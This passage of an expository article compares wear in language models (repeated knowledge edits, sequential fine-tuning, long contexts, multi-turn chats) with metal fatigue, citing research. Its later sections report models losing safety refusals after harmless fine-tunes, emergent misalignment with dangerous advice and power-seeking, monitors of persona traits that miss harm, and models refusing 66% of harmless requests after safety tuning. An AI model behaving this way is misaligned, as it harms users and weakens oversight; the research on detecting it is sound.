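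A case in which the matrix is a single number makes the difference concrete. Let every key be 1, and let every edit ask for an increase of 1. A history-agnostic editor adds 1/2 each time. A history-regularised editor adds 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. A batch-equivalent editor arrives at a total of t/(t + 1). The total changes are:

| Edits | History-agnostic | History-regularised | Batch-equivalent |
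|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 1.00 |

These figures are upper bounds. The total change grows linearly with the number of edits only if all the edits push in the same direction, as in the 400% example. If their directions were unrelated, it would grow with the square root of the number of edits.

The bounds also assume that C_k and C_r stay fixed, which stops being true near collapse. Liu, Zhu and colleagues describe why. In the simple version of the formula, each edit changes the squared norm by

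(‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

New values tend to be longer than old ones, and the difference grows with the norm of the matrix. A larger norm therefore leads to larger edits, which increase the norm further, much as a fatigue crack grows faster the longer it gets. If each edit raised the squared norm by 0.2%, the norm would be 2.7 times its original size after 1,000 edits and about 150 times after 5,000.

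Liu, Zhu and colleagues found growth close to this exponential pattern with MEMIT on Llama 3 and GPT-J. The GPT-J figures from Zhang and colleagues do not fit it, because the norm rose 53-fold over the first 2,000 edits but less than fourfold over the next 8,000. The difference may be due to batching, since Zhang and colleagues applied their edits in groups of 100 and Liu, Zhu and colleagues applied theirs one at a time. Nobody has yet found a single growth curve that holds even for one editor on one model.

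Liu, Zhu and colleagues broke the feedback with one line of code that rescales every new value to the typical length in the unedited model. Across their tests, this raised average editing success from 51.9% to 89.3% and made the usable sequence of edits more than four times as long. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025), a follow-up to the work of Gupta and colleagues, combined a limit on the norm with stopping each search for a new value early, which allowed 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with no loss on general tests.

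### Rounding errors and crowding

Batch-equivalent editing can still degrade because of rounding. The fastest version of the algorithm calculates each new matrix from the previous one, so small errors carry over from edit to edit. After 10,000 CounterFact edits on Qwen3-8B, its success rate was 81.2%. A slower version, which starts from the original weights each time, reached 91.3%, the same as a true batch. The degradation from rounding errors is software aging, and returning to the original weights is a form of rejuvenation.

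The remaining decline, from 98.8% to 91.3%, occurs because the matrix has to hold more facts, which interfere with each other. Applying all 10,000 edits at once causes just as large a decline, so repetition is not the cause. Making the same edits in a different order leaves the matrix in the same condition.

### Candidates for a damage variable

The weight norm is the obvious counterpart to crack length. Anyone with the weights can calculate it without waiting for a wrong answer, which satisfies the first criterion. It generally rises over hundreds of edits, but Liu, Liu and colleagues found that it can drop substantially from one edit to the next, especially in GPT-J. This can happen without any repair, because an edit that changes the weights in the opposite direction to earlier edits cancels part of them.

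The norm does worse on the third criterion, that equal values mean equal risk. In the experiment with random changes, Zhang and colleagues gave every change the same norm, and the harm ranged from severe to negligible depending on the change's direction. Editing with REVIVE still added new facts to GPT-J when the norm had risen by 55%. A rise to 200 times the original value certainly indicates a ruined model, but no published threshold separates safe values from dangerous ones across editors and models. The norm also does not reliably give early warning. With history-regularised MEMIT, it surged at around 6,000 edits, just as the test scores fell.

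The similarity of the strongest directions depends on where the damage is, but in the MEMIT test it changed too late. It can also fail to show damage at all. With REVIVE, the strongest directions stayed perfectly aligned throughout a long run of MEMIT edits, yet models protected by REVIVE kept on average only 86% of their performance on general tests after 10,000 edits.

Another candidate is the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. When it is high, a small error in the input can cause a large error in the output. An editor called PRUNE limits its growth by capping the singular values of the changes, which delays collapse but does not prevent it. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, PRUNE's success rate on Llama 3 was zero after 10,000 edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions. Either PRUNE does not control the condition number well enough, or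 the condition number is only part of the cause.

Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, to detect collapse. Perplexity takes little compute and can be calculated for any language model. But it measures performance, so a rise in perplexity, like a rising failure rate, shows that the model has already got worse. It therefore fails the first criterion.

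A more promising measure is how much the edits have changed the matrix's output for ordinary keys, which Liu, Liu and colleagues also tracked:

‖(W_t − W₀)K₀‖

K₀ is a large collection of keys from ordinary text. Unlike the norm, this measure gives little weight to changes in directions that the model hardly uses. It ranked the three types of editor in the right order, but the researchers did not identify a value at which models fail.

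### Does the growth law belong to the model or the editor?

Engineers can measure the Paris law's constants C and m once for each metal, because ΔK accounts for the load. Edited models have no such constants yet. The editing method affects the results more than the model does. On the same Llama 3 model, MEND failed within 300 edits, SimIE within 6,000, and the batch-equivalent editor not at all. HSE's success rate after 6,000 edits was 65% on Llama 3, 77% on GPT2-XL and 81% on GPT-J.

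Even the grouping of edits seems to affect how many a model can take. AlphaEdit failed on Llama 3 after about 2,000 edits when Liu, Liu and colleagues applied them one at a time. When Zhang and colleagues applied them in groups of 100, the model's general abilities lasted for about 8,000 edits.

Different editors can fairly be compared to different loads on metal, which also cause failure at different times, but ΔK puts all those loads on a common scale. The fifth criterion fails because no such scale exists for edits, so an operator who changes editors has to measure the growth again.

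More edits can even help. Some recent editors keep a running average of the signals from which they calculate each change, and use it to put new signals on a standard scale. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such editors for 20,000 edits on Llama 3. The second half of the edits worked better when it followed the first half than when the researchers skipped the first half. They attribute this to the running average, which becomes more accurate with every edit. When they removed it, performance collapsed. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the editor's records rather than from the model becoming more robust. Even so, anyone using the number of past edits as a measure of wear would wrongly expect the later edits to work worse.

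A model that collapses after repeated edits has worn out by the fresh-copy test, because a new copy could still be edited without trouble and the old one no longer can. But the cause is a design fault in the editor, since a better editor can make the same 10,000 changes and leave the model working. The Patriot also combined wear-out with a design fault, as a faulty time conversion made the running system deteriorate. Repair is as simple here as it was for the Patriot. An operator who has kept the original weights and a list of the edits can reload the model and apply all the edits in one batch.

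### Editing outside the laboratory

The evidence for this kind of wear comes from experiments on open models with at most 13 billion weights, mostly using artificial facts. None of these studies describes a commercial model that its developer maintains through thousands of edits. ROME's inventors presented it as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale training. Zhang and colleagues intend REVIVE only for controlled research and warn that someone could use editing to insert harmful or misleading information.

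Operators can also keep a model's facts current without changing its weights. IKE, for example, places the new fact and some worked examples in the context, while GRACE stores edits in a separate memory. In tests by Liu, Liu and colleagues, both gave the new answer every time after 10,000 edits to Llama 3, as long as the question had its original wording. With rephrased questions, batch-equivalent AlphaEdit, which does edit the weights, succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 51% for IKE and 14% for GRACE. However, it is the only one of the three that can wear out the weights.

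## Continued fine-tuning

Knowledge editing changes one fact at a time. To teach a model a whole task, such as answering legal questions, developers usually train it further on examples of that task, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning works much like the original training, or pre-training, but uses far less data.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and the software scores them and makes the successful ones more likely. Many developers save computing power with LoRA, which trains small extra matrices instead of the original weights. These matrices can later be merged into the weights.

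An organisation may fine-tune the same model again whenever a new task comes up, so the weights go through something like repeated loading. Three things can get worse:

- The model may lose skills it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.
- It may become slower to learn anything new, which they call loss of plasticity.
- Its safety training may weaken, so that it answers harmful requests it used to refuse.

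Forgetting and loss of plasticity are separate problems. A model may get worse at French (forgetting) or become slower to learn Welsh (loss of plasticity), and either can happen without the other.

### Loss of plasticity in smaller networks

Psychologists noticed around 2000 that neural networks can lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed how severe the loss can be in modern networks. They used pictures from 1,000 classes to make a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. They trained the network on 1,200 pictures per task and then tested it on 200 others.

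The network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Neither difficulty nor forgetting explains the decline, because the later tasks were no harder and each test covered only the current pair of classes.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a network on five classes of pictures, then ten, and so on up to 100, and at each stage they also trained a new network from scratch on the same classes. The continually trained network did better at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's.

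Performance can collapse during continued training even when the task stays the same. In a simulation of a walking robot on a floor with constant friction, performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed every attempt.

Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside networks that had lost plasticity. The first was a growing number of dead units. A unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. A unit is dead if it outputs zero for every example, which leaves training with no signal for adjusting its weights. In a series of 800 tasks with scrambled pictures of digits, up to 25% of the units died. Dead units in the first layer could never recover because of the way the inputs were scaled.

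The weights also grew steadily, which tends to slow learning. Finally, the effective rank of the layers fell. Effective rank measures how many independent patterns a layer's outputs contain. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each singular value in their total, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four instead makes up 97% of their sum and the others 1% each, the effective rank is only about 1.2, and most of the layer's units are close to redundant.

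The repair, called continual backpropagation, replaces worn units during training. It scores each unit by how much it contributes to the next layer. Every so often, it gives the lowest-scoring unit new random input weights, as at the start of training, and sets the unit's output weights to zero so that the change does not disturb what the network has learned. In the experiment with 100 classes, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units and eliminated the loss of plasticity. A penalty on large weights also helped, and in the two-class tasks it kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks.

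The number of dead units in the first layer comes close to meeting the second criterion for a damage variable, since it falls only when somebody repairs them. But none of the three signs reliably shows how much plasticity a network has lost. With dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, all three readings were similar to those of ordinary training, but the network lost more plasticity. Shrinking the weights and adding random noise to them led to a lower effective rank than ordinary training, but almost no loss of plasticity.

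### Loss of plasticity in language models

Dohare and colleagues lacked the resources to run such long experiments on large language models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, ran them on small ones, with between 5 million and 314 million weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. At the end of each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese to measure how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy.

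At first, practice in other languages helped most of the models to learn Vietnamese. Later the trend reversed in all of them, sooner in the smaller ones. The two smallest began to get worse after the first cycle, and the model with 83 million weights after the seventh. The changes were small, mostly a few per cent or less. If P is the number of weights, the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins is roughly

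T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

Doubling a model's size therefore makes the decline begin about 1.8 times later. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For a model with 7 billion weights, it predicts a decline after about 9 trillion tokens. Both figures are extrapolations well beyond the largest model in the experiment.

Three of the models also trained on all eight languages mixed together, with no switches between tasks, and they lost plasticity too. With mixed training, the model with 27 million weights fell below its starting point after 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion.

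The internal signs were even less consistent here than in the smaller networks. In the model with 106 million weights, average weight size fell between the 8th and 20th cycles, while learning was getting worse. In the model with 53 million weights, it rose during the first seven cycles, while learning was improving. More than 95% of the units in one layer of that model became nearly inactive. But in the model with 12 million weights, the number of nearly inactive units did not increase after the fifth cycle, although its loss of plasticity was more severe and still growing.

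Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also looked at attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. In some layers, nearly all the heads came to focus on a few positions or to spread their attention almost evenly. One layer stayed in this condition for several cycles and then recovered without repair.

### Models that are harder to tune after more pre-training

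Developers now pre-train small models on far more text than they once thought useful, because the models keep improving. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that this improvement can disappear after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, a version of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, was better with 3 trillion tokens of pre-training than with 2.3 trillion. After the same kind of fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the other on a test of instruction following and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. It was no better than a version with half as much pre-training.

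To find out why, they pre-trained very small models on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more harm the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, also did more harm to models that had trained longer. Pre-training makes a model better but also more fragile. When fragility grows faster than quality, more pre-training makes the fine-tuned model worse.

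This sensitivity to noise is a fairly good candidate for a damage variable. It rose steadily with training in these experiments, and developers can measure it on a copy of the model without waiting for a failure. But the harm also depends on how much somebody later changes the model. After small changes, a more sensitive model can still perform better because it started from a higher level. Size also matters, since models with 7 billion weights did not get worse with up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training.

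The damage also happens before the model enters service. Every copy of the finished OLMo-1B is equally fragile, so for the user the fragility is a design fault. The developers can avoid it by releasing an earlier version.

### KL divergence and forgetting

Forgetting is hard to measure directly because a general model has too many old skills to test. However, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that they could predict how much a model forgets from how far its answers on the new task have moved from those of the original model.

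Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the original model gives answer x with probability p(x), and the tuned model gives it with probability q(x), then

KL = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]

The result is zero if the two models give every answer with the same probability, and large if the tuned model almost never gives answers that the original gave often.

For example, suppose a question has two equally good answers, A and B, and the original model gives each of them half the time. One tuned model gives A 60% of the time, and another gives it 99% of the time. Their divergences from the original are

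0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.02

0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

Both tuned models get full marks on the question, but the second has moved about 80 times as far.

Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning works with answers that the model already gives, so it tends to settle on a solution near the original model. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards the answers in its training examples, which may be far from the model's own. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. As the model learned these tasks, its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning.

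To test the measure more thoroughly, the researchers used a small network that recognised both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it to tell odd digits from even ones, a task with many equally correct answers, and watched its accuracy on clothing. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96), whichever training method they used. Other measures of change did worse:

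| Measure of change | R² in the small network |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, tuned to original | 0.93 |
| Change in weights, spectral norm (largest singular value) | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activity, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Change in weights, L1 norm (sum of absolute values) | 0.34 |

Weight change is therefore a poor guide to forgetting, just as the weight norm was a poor guide to damage from edits. The experimenters also worked out which correct labels would minimize the KL divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the KL divergence matters more than the training method.

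In the language models the fit was weaker, with an R² of 0.71, and later results are weaker still. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the drop in other skills, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less forgetting of instruction following on another. Each of those correlations comes from only six tuned models, so they do not refute the law, but they suggest that the same divergence can come with quite different amounts of forgetting.

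KL divergence can also fall. If further training moved the second model above from 99% back to 50%, its divergence from the original would return to zero. Adding up the divergence of each step would instead give 2.25 (1.61 for the first step and 0.64 for the step back), although the model has ended where it began. The sum would record past changes rather than present condition, a weakness it shares with Miner's sum for metal fatigue.

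Even a real drop in test scores may overstate how much knowledge a model has lost. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes research on "spurious forgetting", in which a model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it properly to the task. The lost performance is recoverable, and keeping the model's lowest layers fixed during training largely prevents the drop.

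### Safety after several harmless fine-tunes

Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of this behaviour as a kind of catastrophic forgetting, since later training no longer reinforces it. The later training data can be entirely harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), one model answered no harmful test requests before fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and 83% of them afterwards. Avoiding the fine-tuning examples that conflicted most with its safety training reduced this to 54%.

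In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how the damage builds up over a series of fine-tunes. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open model from Meta, on medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn. Their safety score, out of 100, combines refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias. The table also shows results for their own method, which steers each update away from directions in the weights that matter for safety and retrains the model on safe answers if refusals drop too far.

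| After training on | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| Programming | 43.6 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 81.6 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the drops grew from 13 points to 18 over the first three steps, then shrank to 11 and 8. Guo and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a floor, because the model keeps refusing some requests regardless of the fine-tuning.

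The order of the first three subjects made little difference, with final scores between 40.5 and 44.9. But order mattered a great deal to Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, who trained Llama-3-8B on writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. These are the percentages of harmful requests that the model answered:

| Order of tasks | Before | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 |
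|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 5.8 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| Code, science, summaries | 5.8 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
| Summaries, code, science | 5.8 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
| Summaries, science, code | 5.8 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 |
| Science, summaries, code | 5.8 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| Science, code, summaries | 5.8 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 |

Every sequence left the model less safe than at the start, but in three of the six, the last fine-tune made it somewhat safer. The same three tasks led to between 20% and 52% compliance, depending on their order. Metal is also sensitive to the order of its loads, but changing the load does not shorten a crack.

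The two studies used different tasks and tests, so their scores are hard to compare. Both included a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. Guo and colleagues gave their version a starting score of 88.7, which is possible only if it refused at least 66% of harmful requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that theirs refused 48% before any fine-tuning.

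Safety can also fall quickly within a single fine-tune. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that the share of harmful answers rose steadily with each pass through the training data. It rose from 1.5% to nearly 100% within 20 passes when the data was harmful, and rose less with mathematics and code. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), however, cites experiments with harmless data in which refusals dropped sharply within five updates. An operator who tests a model only at the end of each fine-tune could miss such a drop while it happens.

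### Measuring refusal and character inside a model

A falling safety score is a count of failures, so the first criterion excludes it as a damage variable. A better candidate would be an internal change that explains the score, possibly a change in the refusal direction. Researchers find this direction by recording a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on harmful and harmless requests and taking the difference between the two averages. In many models, removing this direction from the activations stops most refusals.

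Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far this direction turned during fine-tuning. A cosine similarity of 1 means it did not turn. In Mistral, the similarity was 0.74 after ordinary fine-tuning on the three tasks, and the model answered about 70% of harmful requests, more than before fine-tuning. When the researchers mixed 500 safety examples into each task, the similarity was almost the same, 0.72, but the model answered only 1% of harmful requests, far fewer than before fine-tuning.

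Persona vectors apply the same idea to character. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 to monitor, predict and limit changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. For a trait such as malice, they compare activations for responses that show the trait with activations for responses that do not. The difference gives a direction d. If h₀ is the model's average activation before fine-tuning and h₁ the average afterwards, the shift in the trait is

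(h₁ − h₀) · d

A large positive shift is a warning that the model may have acquired more of the trait. Character can also change during a long conversation, without any training.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extended the method to seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and a tendency to seek power. They fine-tuned four models on various harmful and harmless datasets and measured the traits every ten updates. They called a model dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to ordinary questions were clearly harmful. On datasets new to the monitor, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and raised a false alarm for 2.0% of the safe ones.

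The monitor needs all seven readings, even though most of the movement was along a single line, towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. The distance along that line is not a reliable measure of damage. Two tuned versions of a Llama model had moved almost exactly the same distance, but one gave harmful answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the distance reached its maximum within ten updates and stopped being informative. They expect that users will have to recalibrate the monitor for a new model or training method, so it does not meet the fifth criterion either.

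A low reading can be misleading. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt pushed a model away from a harmful persona throughout fine-tuning. Harmful behaviour rose from about 24% to about 51%, while a push of the same size in a random direction reduced it. This shows that suppressing the indicator does not necessarily suppress the harm, though it is a single result and the intervention might work differently with another training method.

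Some fine-tuning barely affects character. In *Objective Matters* (2026), a Llama model trained on school mathematics showed clear changes in traits such as narcissism only after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. When training included a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, the traits showed virtually no change. The amount of training, like the number of edits, is therefore a poor substitute for a damage variable.

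### Emergent misalignment and sudden change

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a model trained only to write insecure code could also start giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. Later that year Turner and colleagues reported that the change can be abrupt. They used the smallest possible LoRA matrices to follow a single direction in the weights. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), models of several types and sizes learned the harmful direction within a narrow window of training steps.

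An abrupt change would make damage harder to track but not necessarily impossible, since a crack can grow in a wing for years before the wing suddenly breaks. However, nobody has found an internal measure that reliably rises long before misalignment appears. The monitor built by Nghiem and colleagues raised an alarm at or before the point where behaviour became dangerous in 20 of 24 harmful runs. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that its internal measure detects significant drift at about the same time as tests of the model's answers do. Using the measure therefore reduces the need for repeated tests but gives little extra warning.

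It is also unclear how general the abrupt change is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. During the first phase, the direction of the weight changes turned sharply at about step 200, as Turner and colleagues had described. It did not turn sharply in the next two phases, and the turns did not consistently match changes in behaviour.

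Part of the apparent suddenness may come from the scoring. These experiments count an answer as misaligned if another model gives it fewer than 30 points out of 100 for alignment. If a model's typical answer falls steadily from 40 points to 20, the number of misaligned answers will stay near zero for a while and then jump.

The timing varies too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained several large models to write insecure code and saved a version every five steps. Misalignment appeared in only some runs. In two runs of Qwen3-235B that differed only in their random starting conditions, the last safe versions were at steps 24 and 12 of 40. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of the new skill.

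### Further training and saved copies

Metal fatigue is irreversible, but further training can move a fine-tuned model back towards its earlier behaviour. How quickly it does so depends on superficial features of the data. Rao and colleagues first found that about 40 examples of safe advice removed most of the misalignment, and that the model then resisted attempts to misalign it again. They later noticed that the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery and the resistance largely disappeared.

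Continued fine-tuning can also cause new damage. The safety examples that made Mistral refuse nearly all harmful requests also made it refuse 66% of harmless requests that merely looked suspicious, up from 13% in the original model. A gentler method, which trained the model to match the original's output probabilities on the same examples, preserved the original's faults along with its good behaviour. The tuned model answered 47% of harmful requests, compared with 52% for the original, and refused 18% of the suspicious-looking harmless ones, compared with 13%.

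Restoring a saved copy of the weights removes every kind of damage, including dead units and lost skills. A model that has deteriorated through repeated fine-tuning has therefore worn out by the fresh-copy test, because the original would still refuse the request or learn the new task. But the operator loses whatever the model has learned since the copy was made, which is more than the Patriot's operators would have lost by restarting it.

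Developers usually avoid that loss by discarding the old model and training a new one from scratch on the old and new data together. Dohare and colleagues describe this as the most common strategy for adding substantial new data, and note that each round may cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Retraining from scratch, like batch-equivalent editing, never builds on an already altered model. Organisations that give each task its own LoRA matrices, and do not merge them, get the same protection more cheaply, because removing the matrices leaves the original weights unchanged.

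## Long inputs and falling accuracy

A model that answers a question correctly in a short context will often get it wrong in a long one, even though a long input, unlike knowledge edits or fine-tuning, doesn't change the model's weights. Accuracy can begin to fall far below the maximum input length that the model accepts. Researchers call this decline context rot.

Developers measure the length of a context in tokens. In English, 1,000 tokens are about 750 words, so a million tokens can hold several long novels. Context length grows with use and is easy to measure, so it is an obvious candidate for a damage variable.

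### How attention spreads over a longer text

A model draws on its context through attention heads. For each new token, a head works in three steps:

1. It gives every token in the context a score for how relevant it seems.
2. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1.
3. It adds up the information from all the tokens in proportion to their shares.

If token i has the score sᵢ, its share is

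exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

where the sum runs over every token in the context. Suppose one token holds the answer and has a score of 8, while all the others score 0. With 1,000 other tokens, the answer gets 75% of the attention. With 10,000 it gets 23%, and with 100,000 only 3%. To keep its share, its score would have to rise by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length. A real model has many heads, and training can teach them to score more sharply, so dilution makes a decline likely but not inevitable.

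Irrelevant text does more harm if it resembles the answer. In the same example, one misleading token with a score of 8 takes as much attention as nearly 3,000 unrelated ones.

The position of evidence may also affect accuracy. Models often make less use of evidence in the middle of a context than at either end, and a model may handle related passages badly when they are far apart if its training data rarely included such cases. Longer inputs can also require more work, such as tracking more events.

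### Context rot in 18 models

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and versions of Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on simple tasks and found that accuracy fell as inputs grew longer. Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that developers don't have to put whole documents into the context, so it benefits if customers believe that long contexts work badly. However, it published its code, and other researchers have found similar declines.

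In the main test, Chroma hid one sentence in a collection of essays or scientific papers and asked a question that only this sentence answered. One question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the answer was to write every week. Chroma then added more and more irrelevant text while keeping the question and the hidden sentence the same. Accuracy fell, and it fell faster when the question was less similar in meaning to the hidden sentence. The better models answered these less similar questions well when the input was short, so the questions themselves were not too hard.

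Chroma then added distractors, which were sentences on the same subject that did not answer the question, such as advice from a professor. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer inputs. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

All 18 models also did better on average when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the irrelevant text into random order, which left the length and the words unchanged. Chroma has no explanation for this.

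Another experiment used 306 questions about chat histories. Every model answered more accurately from about 300 tokens of relevant extracts than from the full histories, which averaged 113,000 tokens.

In the repeated-words task, a model had to copy a list that repeated one word, such as "apple", with a single different word somewhere in it. The lists ranged from 25 to 10,000 words. Copying generally got worse with length, although GPT-4 Turbo copied lists of about 500 words better than some shorter ones. At 5,000 words, a small model called Qwen3-8B began to write about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach. Because the model had to copy the whole list, longer inputs also required longer outputs.

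### Falling accuracy with perfect retrieval

A model might fail on a long input because it cannot find the relevant passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule this out. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and inserted essays between the information needed for the answer and the question. In a separate request, they asked the model to recite the information and the question word for word.

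Accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% as inputs grew, even where the models could retrieve everything. For example, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems exactly from inputs of 30,000 tokens, about as many as from short inputs, but its accuracy on the problems was 24.2 percentage points lower. The model recited the problems in a separate request, so this result shows that it could retrieve the evidence, but not that it did so while solving them.

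The researchers next replaced the essays with whitespace, which should distract a model very little. Llama's score for adding three numbers from a list fell by 48 points with 30,000 tokens of whitespace. Finally, they masked the inserted tokens so that attention skipped them. This left the model with the same visible text as in the short version, but with a large gap in position between the evidence and the question. Llama solved only 7% of the programming problems with a gap of 30,000 tokens, compared with 57% without one.

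Masking rules out dilution, because hidden tokens receive no attention, but it doesn't remove the distance between the evidence and the question. In another control, Du and colleagues kept that distance constant by putting the whitespace before the evidence and the question directly after the evidence. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points, though the whitespace could still draw attention. Length "alone" therefore probably reduces accuracy in at least two ways. Du and colleagues favour an explanation based on training, in which models learn to work better at some positions than at others.

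The larger commercial models' accuracy changed much less. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 on general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. Du and colleagues tested exact recitation only on two small open models, partly because the commercial ones sometimes refused to recite. The evidence for a decline despite perfect retrieval therefore comes from those two models.

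The repair is to have the model recite the relevant evidence first, then solve the problem from the recitation alone in a new, much shorter prompt. On school mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of essays added, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight Mistral model from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored with no added text. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a standard long-context test. The method depends on accurate retrieval, because any evidence the model fails to copy is missing from the second prompt.

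### Instructions spread over several turns

People often explain what they want a piece at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. They split complete instructions into pieces, and another model played a user who revealed at most one piece per turn. Average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once.

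To separate lost ability from lost consistency, the researchers ran each conversation ten times. They defined aptitude as the 90th-percentile score and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, so the models could still do the tasks fairly well but did so much less consistently. If a model's good attempts scored 95 and its bad ones 70, these changes would lower the scores to about 80 and 27.

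Splitting the instruction across two turns was enough to cause the problem, and splitting it more finely made little difference. The models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too early and then rely on that answer even after the user supplied information that contradicted it. This resembles self-conditioning, in which a model's own errors in the context lead to more errors. Even at temperature zero, good and bad attempts differed by about 30 points.

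The researchers also tried repeating the instructions, with these average scores on four tasks:

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of the pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with every earlier piece repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with the full list at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

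The second and last rows approximate a fresh-copy test. In both, the final message contains the full list, but in the last row a conversation comes before it. GPT-4o scores about 14 points lower with that conversation, and a user could regain those points by pasting the list into a new session.

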